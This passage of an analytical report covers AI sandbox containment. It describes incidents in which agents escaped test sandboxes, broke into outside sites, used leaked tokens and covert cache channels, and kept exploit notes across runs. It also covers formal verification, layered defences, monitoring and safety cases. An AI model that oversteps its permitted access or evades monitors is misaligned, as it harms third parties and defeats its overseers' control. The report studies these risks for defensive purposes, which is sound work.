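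Anthropic argues that these incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The company has an interest in that distinction, and Opus 4.7's behaviour counts against it. But the argument convincingly explains how the models reached the internet. The network was open, and the models used only basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords, against the organisations they found.

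OpenAI (2026) reports a similar incident at Irregular, in which a setting left an evaluation connected to the internet, the fictional target again shared its name with a real site, and an OpenAI model broke into that site without needing a zero-day. Irregular told OpenAI about related incidents involving other AI companies in the same testing environment.

The UK's AISI deliberately gave agents internet access in an evaluation that began on 25 July. The agents were allowed to attack only certain simulated networks, but their instructions didn't explain how they could use the internet. AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test's limits. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models.

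In one of the two cases, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public, and opened accounts with outside services. In the other, it made a server holding exploit code reachable from the internet, but the attempted attack failed. The network connection worked as AISI intended, so the main weakness was in the policy and how AISI had explained it to the agents.

### OpenAI's DNS error in September

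By 20 September OpenAI had replaced much of the environment that failed in July. It had required microVMs for research workloads of this kind, reduced their network access and removed Artifactory from them. A model in training still gained limited internet access through the DNS misconfiguration that led OpenAI to start its red-team exercise. DNS lookups had also provided a way out of Amazon's Code Interpreter.

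The microVMs couldn't have prevented this error because it was in the network settings. The September episode seems to have been much less serious than July's, but it shows that removing one troublesome service didn't close every egress path.

### Did an agent leave a virtual machine through a zero-day in July?

In July, SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* reported that researchers at Accomplish AI had used a Linux flaw, CVE-2026-46331, to let Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent out of a virtual machine on a Mac. The article called the flaw a zero-day, but according to the news site tbreak, developers had fixed it in mid-June. The virtual machine's software still hadn't received the fix by July.

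The kernel flaw can't have been enough for the escape, because the guest ran Linux and the host ran macOS. A Linux flaw could give the agent more power only inside the guest. *Researchers Walk an AI Agent Out of Its Sandbox* (2026) explains that the researchers combined the kernel flaw with four gaps in the product's design. They set up the attack themselves, so it was a demonstration, not an incident. The August test by Trail of Bits is better evidence that an agent can use zero-days to escape a virtual machine.

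### Causes and detection times

| Incident | Layer that failed | Cause | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI training, 26 May | Package service | Request-forgery flaw in a permitted service | Noticed within days, but no security incident opened until 5 July |
| OpenAI evaluation, 26 June | Package service's credential system | Zero-day and shared credential | Alert the next day; takeover recognised after 9 days |
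| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 8–13 July | Container and package service, then Hugging Face's data processing | Zero-days, exposed user credentials and a permitted service | OpenAI: 11.5 days from first internet access; Hugging Face: about 2 days from first break-in |
| OpenAI's own network, 19 July | Kernel shared by containers | Known, unpatched flaw | Alert about 4 hours before the kernel escape |
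| Anthropic at Irregular, from April | Network settings | Misconfiguration | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest case |
| OpenAI at Irregular, reported 29 July | Network settings | Misconfiguration | No start date published |
| AISI, from 25 July | Policy for internet use | Internet access without clear limits | 3 days, then about an hour to contain |
| OpenAI training, 20 September | DNS settings | Misconfiguration | Less than 11 days, since training resumed on 1 October |

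These incidents can't be used to estimate how often sandboxes fail, because the list includes only escapes that somebody noticed and made public. Anthropic found its three cases because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and the two affected organisations it managed to contact hadn't noticed anything. As with CVE numbers, the count depends partly on how hard people search. The detection times are also biased towards short ones, because an escape that takes two years to discover can't be in the table yet.

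We also don't know how many runs took place without an escape, except in Anthropic's case, where the figures give about one harmful run in 23,500. But that rate depends on how many runs had an open connection and how many agents had a reason to use it. It also leaves out runs in which Claude reached the internet without breaking into anything, so it isn't the chance that a correctly configured sandbox will fail.

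It is also unclear what counts as one failure. The cases at Irregular may all come from a single mistake, although they affected several AI companies. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one failure, because the agents got out through one package service, or as about 700, because that many agents took part.

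## Can mathematical proof give more assurance than testing?

Testing checks a program only on the inputs that somebody tried, so an attacker can look for flaws in the rest. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification for every possible input. The best-known verified system for isolating programs is seL4, a microkernel that manages memory, runs programs and passes messages between them. Ordinary programs outside the kernel handle files, networking and device drivers.

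### The seL4 proof

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) compares three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification describes what each system call does, but not how. It has about 4,900 lines, written for Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The third is the kernel itself, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language.

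The researchers proved that the C code refines the executable specification, which in turn refines the abstract one. One description refines another if it never does anything that the other doesn't allow. The proof uses a relation *R* that links each state *s* of the lower description to a state σ of the higher one. For every operation, the researchers had to show:

if *R*(σ, *s*) holds and the lower description can go from *s* to *s*′, then the higher one can go from σ to some σ′ for which *R*(σ′, *s*′) holds.

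If the kernel starts in a state that matches one in the specification, every state it later reaches will also match one. If a malicious request could make the C code overwrite another program's memory, the resulting state would match nothing in the specification, and the proof would fail at that operation.

Most of the work went into proving invariants, which are facts that stay true whatever the kernel does. One is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the right type. A use-after-free error, such as Januscape, would violate it. The researchers proved more than 150 invariants by showing that every kernel operation preserves them.

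The proof assumes nothing about the programs that run on the kernel. They may make any request and change any memory they can access, so the proof covers all programs, "be they benign, buggy, or malicious". No number of failed attacks can show that the kernel meets its specification for every program. If the proof's assumptions hold, an attacker cannot make the kernel violate that specification, no matter how much they search.

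Verifying the C code also uncovered 144 defects that ordinary use had missed. Student projects and a port to another processor had turned up 16 before verification began in earnest. The total of 160 is about 18 per thousand lines, within McConnell's range for delivered software. Many were simple typos, but even simple mistakes could often crash the kernel or create a vulnerability.

Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took about 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 11 were specific to seL4 and the rest went into research and tools. The proof is 200,000 lines long and covers 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. At 11 person-years for 7,500 lines, a proof of Firecracker's 50,000 lines would take about 73 person-years, and a proof of Linux's 40 million lines would take nearly 60,000. The real figures would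 probably be higher, because larger programs have more parts that can break each other's invariants, and because existing code is harder to verify than code written with a proof in mind.

Developers also have to update the proof when they change the code. One new system call took a day to write and less than a week to verify, but a set of large new features took 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify. Linux developers make thousands of changes per release, so they couldn't work this way.

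### From a correct kernel to an isolated program

A correct kernel doesn't necessarily isolate programs, because its specification allows them to share memory. In seL4, a program can use an object, such as a region of memory or a message channel, only if it holds a capability for that object. A capability is a token, kept by the kernel, that identifies the object and lists what the holder may do with it.

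*Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, a later article by the seL4 researchers and their colleagues, describes proofs that capabilities prevent any program from gaining more authority than the access policy gives it or changing data that the policy doesn't let it change. With a stricter configuration, no program can learn anything about another without permission, except possibly through timing.

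A complete Linux system can run as a guest on seL4, and an attacker who takes over that system still has to get past the verified kernel. The virtual machine monitor also runs outside the kernel, so a flaw in it exposes only that guest. An ordinary hypervisor such as KVM is part of an unverified kernel.

The guarantees depend on the configuration. A running system can have tens of thousands of objects and capabilities, and a single wrong one may break the isolation between components. The researchers therefore built CAmkES, a tool that generates the configuration from a description of the system's components and their connections. It also generates a proof that the configuration allows only those connections. Another proof shows that a precise model of the start-up program sets up the configuration correctly, but it doesn't cover the program's actual code.

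People still have to decide which connections to allow. If each of OpenAI's containers had run in its own guest on seL4, the kernel exploit of 19 July would have given the agents control of only that guest. But seL4 would still have delivered the agents' permitted requests to Artifactory, and it would not have corrected the network settings at Irregular.

### What the proof assumes

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the points at which the guarantee could still fail.

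| Assumption | Why it could fail |
|---|---|
| The assembly code is correct | About 340 lines on ARM processors, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel, are outside the proof |
| The boot code leaves the kernel in a sound state | About 1,200 lines are outside the proof |
| The hardware works as the model predicts | A fault such as Rowhammer can change protected memory |
| The kernel manages caches and address translation correctly | The code for this is in the unverified assembly layer |
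| The kernel's own memory accesses behave normally | People, not the proof checker, made sure that the list of conditions was complete |
| Devices don't overwrite the kernel | Many disk and network devices write to memory directly, so their drivers need verification or hardware limits |
| The hardware model includes every channel for information | It leaves out timing, so the confidentiality proof does too |

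The 2009 proof also relied on the compiler, which turns C into machine instructions. On some processors, automatic tools now check the compiler's output against the C code, so the compiler is no longer part of the trusted computing base.

The original proof covers the seL4 kernel running on one processor core. Cloud servers have dozens, so a company that runs seL4 on all of them can't rely on that proof alone. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes the proof for several cores as work in progress.

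The proof's guarantee is no more certain than its assumptions, but listing them makes a review much easier, because experts can examine a few hundred lines of assembly far more closely than millions of lines of Linux.

### The attack on a helicopter

HACMS, a DARPA program, tested seL4 against professional attackers, using vehicles that included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, report that a red team first had six weeks with the original vehicles, their documentation and their source code. The team found serious vulnerabilities in all of the vehicles and gained enough control of the helicopter to crash it or send it anywhere they liked.

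The engineers then rebuilt much of the software. They divided the helicopter's mission computer, which communicates with the ground and directs the flight computer, into two partitions on seL4. One held the security-critical code, and the other ran Linux and the camera software, which nobody had verified. The red team again had six weeks and the source code. Fisher adds in *DARPA’s HACMS Program* that team members had also attended design meetings.

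This time the team couldn't break in from outside. The researchers had also given it root access to the Linux partition, which put the team in the position of an AI agent that has taken over its guest system. The team could do what it liked to the camera software, but it couldn't get out of the partition or disrupt the vehicle's operation. In one test, the team attacked from inside the quadcopter's Linux partition during a flight and destroyed the camera software, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

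In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot aboard while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems but didn't affect flight safety.

The team's failure is more informative because its earlier success showed that it could find flaws in six weeks. But the original vehicles were much easier targets, and the quadcopter had almost no security. The rules also excluded physical and hardware attacks, which a state team could try. The team's main task was to disrupt the vehicle, so the test gives little evidence about quiet leaks of data. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards managed the programme for DARPA and had an interest in its success.

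HACMS didn't prove the whole helicopter secure. Much of the critical software was written in a language that prevents memory errors but not logic errors, and the final argument about the system's security was informal.

### Where verified systems still have bugs

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. All three coordinate copies of data or programs on several servers. The researchers reviewed the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs.

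Eleven of the flaws were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the operating system. Verdi's shim, for example, treated each network read as a complete request, so receiving only part of a request could crash the server. Another flaw in the shim was a security vulnerability that let a client hide extra commands inside a request.

Three bugs were in the verification tools, and two of these could make a tool accept an incorrect program. The remaining two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification, for instance, didn't require each request to take effect exactly once, so the proof didn't guarantee that it would.

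The researchers searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified protocols. They did find many protocol bugs in the records of mature unverified systems. This is good evidence that the proofs worked, though all three verified systems were research prototypes and nobody can know how many bugs the search missed.

Compilers show a similar pattern. Fisher and colleagues describe a tool that tested C compilers with random programs and found 325 bugs. In CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, it found bugs only in a part that the proof didn't yet cover and in the model of the hardware. The tool found errors in the middle stages of every other compiler, but none in CompCert's verified middle stages after about six years of processor time.

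The interfaces where Fonseca and colleagues found the bugs usually had only a few hundred lines of code. Their testing tool, which concentrates on these interfaces, detects 13 of the 16 bugs. On a sandbox built on seL4, an attacker would probably start with the device drivers, the network proxy and the start-up code, so testers should start there too.

### How correct software leaks through hardware

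A processor can leak data even when the software's checks are correct. To save time, it predicts the result of a check and starts on the instructions that follow. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but those instructions may have already changed what is in the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. In a Spectre attack, the attacker can infer secret data from these changes by measuring which memory accesses are fast.

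Two programs that want to communicate can use a shared cache without any wrong guesses. To send a 1, the first program loads enough data to push the second program's data out of part of the cache. To send a 0, it does nothing. The second program then times how long it takes to reread its own data. A slow read means 1 and a fast one means 0. Neither program reads the other's memory, so no access check fails. OpenAI's agents used this kind of channel between microVMs in the 2026 red-team exercise.

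In 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich published VMScape, a Spectre attack in which a guest virtual machine reads the memory of the host program that runs it. It affected AMD's Zen 1 through Zen 5 processors and some older Intel ones. On a Zen 4 processor, it read 32 bytes per second from QEMU, one such host program. At that rate, reading a 100-gigabyte file would take about a century, but a strong encryption key is only 32 bytes long.

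In the same year, researchers at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam combined a processor flaw from 2018 with a Spectre-type weakness in KVM. On Google's cloud, they read a web server's private key from a virtual machine set up to simulate another customer's. Google already had defences against both kinds of flaw, but they didn't stop the combination.

The seL4 researchers want the kernel to control timing as it already controls memory, which they call time protection. The kernel gives each program its own part of the shared cache and clears the processor's private caches before another program runs. It also makes every switch take the same time, so the next program can't learn anything from the delay about what the previous one did. Trustworthy Systems has evaluated such mechanisms in seL4 but says the formal work on their correctness is still under way.

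Even a finished proof would need a reliable description of everything in the processor that affects timing, and manufacturers seldom publish one. Some processors also have no way to clear all the stored state that affects timing. An operator can avoid many of these timing channels by giving each customer a separate computer, but this costs more and doesn't stop leaks over a network.

### Is containment undecidable?

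Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in a journal in 2021) that no algorithm can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any person. If their argument also applied to sandboxes, proofs like seL4's would be pointless.

The argument relies on Alan Turing's result that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program stops. Suppose a procedure called Harm could decide whether any program will harm people. Take any program *T* and input *I*, and write a new program that runs *T* on *I* and then does something harmful. The new program does harm only if *T* stops. Harm could therefore decide whether any program stops, which Turing showed is impossible, so Harm can't exist.

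The proof is correct, but it concerns a different task from sandboxing. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if a control strategy blocks it when it would harm people and lets it act when it wouldn't. A sandbox doesn't have to make that distinction. It can block all internet access, including harmless access, without predicting what the program inside will do. The seL4 integrity proof works this way, so it applies to every program, including those whose behaviour nobody can predict.

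Turing's result also rules out only a single procedure that works for all programs. People can still prove that a particular program has a particular property, as Klein and colleagues did for seL4. One step of the undecidability proof even assumes that containment works, where *T* can't hurt anyone while it runs because it is "isolated from the external world".

Alfonseca and colleagues thought formal verification was useless here because it works only for restricted programs, and a superintelligence wouldn't be one. Their objection is reasonable for the AI itself, but the sandbox is a separate and much simpler program. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) argues that even some AI systems could be proven safe, if developers built them from components already proven safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021),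 from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risks, replied that Alfonseca and colleagues' argument doesn't rule out practical safety work.

Undecidability does matter for what people take out of the sandbox. No general procedure can determine whether a program written by a confined AI would be harmful to run elsewhere. People can reject every program they can't prove safe, but they will also reject many harmless ones.

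### What Common Criteria levels certify

Most customers can't judge a proof themselves, so they may look for a certificate. Common Criteria is an international standard under which approved laboratories evaluate security products. Its Evaluation Assurance Levels run from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means the evaluators demanded more evidence, not that the product has more security features.

| Level | Typical evidence | Attacker that the evaluators consider |
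|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Basic tests of the product's functions | Basic |
| EAL4 | Detailed design, source code and independent tests | Slightly above basic |
| EAL5 | Partly formal description of the design | Moderate |
| EAL6 | More rigorous and structured design evidence | High |
| EAL7 | Formal description of the design, with proofs | High |

A Common Criteria certificate covers only the claims in a document called the security target, which also lists assumptions about users and surroundings. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a certificate at level EAL4 in 2002. The requirements it met assumed that users were well managed and not hostile, and that attempts to break the rules would be casual or accidental. The certificate was therefore little help to anyone who wanted to confine a determined attacker.

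seL4's proof extends to its source code, which EAL7 doesn't require. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* notes that even the proof about a model of seL4's start-up program, one of the weaker parts of the verification, goes beyond EAL7's requirements. Klein and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that EAL6 certification costs $10,000 per line of code, which would come to $87 million for seL4. They argue that a proof would give far more assurance for less money, although they were promoting their own method.

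A certificate covers some things that a proof does not, including the manuals, the delivery process and the developers' working methods. But it applies only to a particular version and configuration, so an operator who installs an urgent security fix may no longer be running the certified product.

### How far AI has cut the cost of proof

AI models are well suited to writing proofs because a small, trusted program can check the result. Isabelle rejects a proof with a faulty step, so a person doesn't have to trust the model. The main risk is a bug in the checker, like the ones Fonseca and colleagues found in other verification tools. A model that tries thousands of proofs might find such a bug by accident or on purpose, so checking the proof again with an independent checker is a sensible precaution.

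In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write proofs for seL4. They gave it each theorem along with the relevant definitions and previously proved facts. It proved 341 of 660 theorems (51.67%). The best earlier result on seL4, using OpenAI's GPT-4, was 27.06% on a different set of 340 theorems, so the difference between the two figures is only a rough measure of the improvement.

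The model had trained on other seL4 proofs, though not on those for the test theorems. A new kernel would have no existing proofs to train on. But the model also proved 53.88% of 451 theorems from three other security-related projects, so some of what it learned applies beyond seL4.

The test measured how many theorems the AI proved, but not how much working time it saved. People had already written the specification, chosen the theorems and found the supporting facts. In the first refinement stage, Klein and colleagues spent 80% of their effort establishing invariants, so an AI that is given those invariants avoids much of the hardest work. If the theorems it can prove account for a quarter of the labour (an invented figure), a proof that took 11 person-years would still take about eight.

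Other researchers combine language models with older tools. In *IsabeLLM* (2026), a model drafts a proof for a protocol that keeps several computers in agreement, and Isabelle's automatic prover tries to repair the steps that fail. If errors remain, the model tries again. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) also searches through many partial proofs, and the paper uses a seL4 theorem to show why language models struggle with such work on their own.

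Zhang and colleagues used a model with only about seven billion parameters, small enough for a company to run on its own hardware, and *IsabeLLM* used versions of DeepSeek-R1. The strongest models of late 2026 could probably do better. Cheaper proofs would help most with the drivers, proxies and start-up code around a verified kernel, which developers often leave unverified because of the cost. They would also make it practical to update a proof after every change to the code. But a proof checker can't check whether the specification forbids the right things, so people will still have to read the specification carefully, especially if an AI wrote it as well as the proof.

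## How much confidence can containment justify?

A proof can make one boundary very reliable, but nearly every sandbox also depends on code that nobody has verified. Designers therefore put several boundaries around a program, hoping that an attacker who gets through one will be stopped by the next. The extra boundaries help a great deal only if they fail for different reasons.

### The arithmetic of layers

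Stuart Madnick and John Donovan argued for layered protection in *Application and Analysis of the Virtual Machine Approach to Information System Security and Isolation* (1973). On an ordinary shared computer, a hostile user has to defeat only the operating system to reach other people's data. If every user has a separate virtual machine, the hostile user has to defeat both the operating system and the hypervisor. Madnick and Donovan thought this was much harder because the two programs protect data by independent mechanisms, so an attack that works on one will probably fail on the other.

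Suppose a system has two layers of containment, and each fails in 1 attack out of 100. If the failures are independent, both layers fail in 1 attack out of 10,000. But if a tenth of each layer's failures have a shared cause that defeats both layers at once, the attacker gets through in 10 attacks out of 10,000 from shared causes alone. Separate failures coincide in about 0.8 more (0.9% × 0.9%), so the total is about 11 in 10,000, or about 11 times the figure for independent layers.

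A third layer with the same weakness would only reduce the total from 10.8 to 10.0 in 10,000. Removing half of the causes shared by the original two layers would reduce it to about 6. Once a sandbox has two decent layers, looking for shared causes is probably a better use of effort than adding another layer.

Madnick and Donovan also assume that the attacker starts outside both layers. Many AI agents have root access in their own virtual machines because they need it to install software. Such an agent is already past the first layer, so only the hypervisor and whatever lies beyond it should count toward confidence in containment.

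### What layers have in common

Layers often share code. The guest and the host usually both run Linux, so one kernel bug may help an attacker twice, first inside the virtual machine and then outside it.

They also share credentials and services. OpenAI's agents at first shared one credential for the package service Artifactory. Misusing that service let them get around the internet block, the separation between agents and the protection of stored secrets. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concludes that controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be "robust and independent of one another".

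People can also be a shared cause of failure. An administrator whose account can change the sandbox, the network rules and the monitoring is a single point of failure for all three. Outside suppliers can have the same effect, as when network settings at the testing company Irregular exposed the models of several AI companies.

Finally, layers on one machine share its hardware. OpenAI's red-team agents found three ways to communicate between isolated tasks besides the processor cache, according to Tom's Hardware. They varied how heavily they used shared storage, competed for processor time in a shared container, and used a store of certificates in OpenAI's offline copy of the web. Adding a second hypervisor to the same computer would not have given the agents separate processors or disks.

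### Why independent teams make similar mistakes

Having two teams build the layers without talking to each other isn't enough to avoid shared causes. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). They studied systems in which several teams write the same program, so that the other versions can outvote a faulty one.

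Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let θ(*x*) be the chance that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input *x*. Even if the teams work independently, the chance that two programs both fail on a random input is

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Otherwise, the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

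The same reasoning applies to sandboxes if *x* is an idea for an attack. Suppose 98% of ideas never work on any layer, and the other 2% work on half of the layers that teams might build. Each layer fails against 1% of ideas on average, as in the earlier example. But even if two teams never communicate, 2% × ½ × ½ of ideas, or 50 in 10,000, work on both layers.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989) to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the chance that both programs fail is

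average of θ_A × average of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance can be negative, meaning that inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. Two programs with negative covariance fail together less often than independent ones would. If the difficult 2% of ideas is completely different for each layer, no single idea defeats both. If half of those ideas are the same, both layers fail against 25 in 10,000, which is far worse than the 1 in 10,000 expected if they failed independently.

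Programmers find many of the same things hard. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification and ran a million tests on each. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), they reported that the programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. This is a good reason to build layers from different kernels, languages and hardware, to give different people control of them, and to distrust any calculation that simply multiplies the layers' failure rates.

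### An attacker who keeps a foothold

These models describe a random input, but an attacker chooses inputs and can attack one layer at a time. Suppose each attempt on a layer has a 1% chance of success. If every failure puts the attacker back outside both layers, getting through both takes about 10,000 fresh starts on average. If the attacker can stay inside the first layer while working on the second, getting through both takes about 200 attempts on average, 100 on each layer.

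Replacing a sandbox with a clean copy after every failure helps a lot, but only if the attacker loses what it has learned. OpenAI's agents kept notes and working exploits in Artifactory, so ending one run didn't set back the others.

A model can make more use of a foothold during a long run. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities for unwanted actions, and staff saw failures that OpenAI's earlier evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access while it built new evaluations and a monitor that follows the whole task.

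### Escape as a race

A boundary that will eventually fail can still be useful if it holds long enough for somebody to respond. Winn Schwartau's *Time Based Security* (1999) defines a system as secure if its protection holds for longer than it takes to detect an attack and then react.

Some of the virtual machines that Trail of Bits attacked were weaker than others. The agent crashed the outdated host after about an hour but needed about 12 hours to escape from the newest, stripped-down version. Its attempts also froze the host, and the writer mainly had to restart the machine by hand. An operator who treated such a crash as an alarm could have stopped the agent before it escaped.

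In July 2026, OpenAI took eleven and a half days to notice that agents had internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets much shorter targets. The monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, if staff cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they must pause the activity.

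That rule would probably have changed what happened in June, when responders correctly traced an alert to an evaluation but let the evaluation continue. The alert wasn't a false alarm, so the rule would have required them to pause the evaluation.

OpenAI has also built a central switch called Control Room. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the software running a model must get authorization from Control Room before it produces an answer. The model's output ends within 35 seconds of somebody deciding to stop a task. If Control Room itself fails, it blocks all requests from frontier research models, so an attacker can't keep one running by crashing the switch. With the two half-hour targets, the whole response should take about an hour.

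Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* gives some evidence that OpenAI can meet these targets. In the September incident, the monitors flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. When OpenAI replayed the July records through its new monitors, they raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

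The September result is better evidence than the July replay because OpenAI didn't know beforehand what the monitors would have to detect. It is also unclear when the 30 minutes in the July replay began. Agents had first reached the internet about three days before the break-in, so the 30 minutes may be counted from a later escape.

### Missed alerts matter more than slow ones

Suppose an escaped agent takes 30 hours on average to do serious harm, with the same chance in every hour, and staff respond to an alert in one hour. The agent does the harm before staff respond in 1 − e^(−1/30), or about 3%, of the escapes that the monitor catches. If the monitor misses one escape in ten, the chance of harm after an escape is about 13%. Responding in a minute instead of an hour would reduce this to 10%. Catching 99% of escapes, while still taking an hour to respond, would reduce it to about 4%.

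Some harm takes much less than 30 hours. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published was online for about an hour, and 15 systems ran it. Operators can slow larger thefts by limiting outgoing traffic. At one megabyte per second, 100 gigabytes takes about 28 hours to copy. But no practical limit would slow the theft of a password, which fits in a single message.

Monitoring can also fail for the same reason as the sandbox. An agent that controls the host may be able to disable a monitor running there or give it false records. Reuters reported in *The Straits Times* that outside reviewers had found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring and had not verified the fixes.

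TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* says that OpenAI's monitors currently catch all attempts to get around its security. The statement that ETV Bharat reproduced says only that the red team found no route that was both easy to exploit and possible to hide. A company that relies on monitoring should go by the narrower claim.

### Which claim can a company defend?

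The claim that a sandbox cannot be escaped covers every attacker, every method and any amount of effort, so one unknown flaw that allows escape makes it false. Failed attacks can't establish the claim, and a proof can do so only for the properties it covers and under the assumptions it makes.

People can test the claim that an attacker with a given ability and budget is unlikely to escape before defenders respond. Safe makers have long tested claims of this kind. Under a standard from the US testing company UL, a safe earns the rating TL-30 if experts with common tools can't get through its door in 30 minutes of working time. Buyers know that such a safe can still be opened, so they add an alarm and make sure that guards can arrive in less than half an hour.

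RAND researchers proposed a comparable scale for AI companies in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Each of the scale's five security levels is defined by the attackers it should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
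| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | About 10 people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state teams | About 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 people, years | Up to $1 billion |

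RAND's authors judged that companies couldn't yet reach SL5 and would need help from governments to get there.

The scale is meant for keeping thieves out, whereas a sandbox has to keep an agent in. It also assumes that attackers with more money have more skill, which isn't true of AI agents. A hundred runs at SandboxEscapeBench's larger budget would cost at least about $4,000, which is within an SL2 attacker's budget. But the agent in the Trail of Bits test found three zero-days in half a day, which few hackers at that level could do. The writer recommends treating such agents as an "advanced persistent threat", a term for skilled attackers, often working for a state, who stay on one target for a long time. A claim about an agent should therefore name the model and its computing budget, since the money spent is a poor measure of its skill.

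### A short safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that argues, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also ties the argument to a particular context, and describes the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as still young.

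A containment claim for a week of testing might be that 100 agents, all running the same named model and each with 100 million tokens, have less than a 1% chance of getting code or data onto the internet before staff stop them. This example uses invented test results.

| Premise | Evidence | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The virtual machines hold | The Trail of Bits escapes suggest giving this little credit | 50% |
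| Staff stop an escaped agent in time | They stopped all 30 staged escapes | At most 10% |
| The network boundary holds against agents that control the host | 30 red-team exercises of the same size all failed to cross it | At most 10% |
| Hardly any shared cause defeats these protections together (weakest premise) | A review of common code, accounts, services and staff | 0.4% |
| The agents are no more capable than the red team | The red team used the same model and also had the source code | Assumed to hold |

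Without shared causes, the chance that all three protections fail is 50% × 10% × 10%, or 0.5%. Adding 0.4% for shared causes gives 0.9%, just under the limit.

The two 10% limits come from the rule of three (3/30). The 30 network exercises would use 300 billion tokens, roughly the scale of the red-team exercise that OpenAI ran during its training pause, so a large AI company could afford them.

No comparable test supports the 0.4%. It would take about 750 exercises without a failure to show by testing alone that shared causes are this rare. The figure depends instead on the reviewers' belief that they have found everything the protections have in common. If the true figure were 5%, the total would be 5.5%, however well the separate tests had gone. By comparison, if the virtual machines were certain to fail, the total would rise only to 1.4%.

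The following changes would void the case:

- The company uses a stronger model, trains the old one further or gives it better tools.
- The agents get more tokens, or find a way to keep notes from one week to the next.
- Somebody changes the kernel, the network rules or the list of permitted services without repeating the tests.
- The monitor stops working and the agents keep running.
- Anyone discovers an escape route that the tests missed.

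A 1% chance of escape each week, if the weeks are independent, adds up to a 41% chance of at least one escape over a year. A company that plans to test all year should set its risk limit for the whole year.

Writing a safety case doesn't guarantee that anyone will look hard for problems. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, although its safety case was complete on paper. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official report, found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work largely as a paperwork exercise and missed the danger. An AI company whose sandbox has a clean record could easily make the same mistake.

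### OpenAI's proposal for training

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 required safeguards during development as well as at release for models with "Critical" capabilities. In August 2026 OpenAI said that its upcoming model Astra might reach that level in cybersecurity. It applied its strictest rules to Astra and required that compromising one workload or service should not be enough to reach the internet. That requirement is a direct attempt to remove the kind of shared cause that Artifactory had been.

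OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because new abilities appear with each stronger model.

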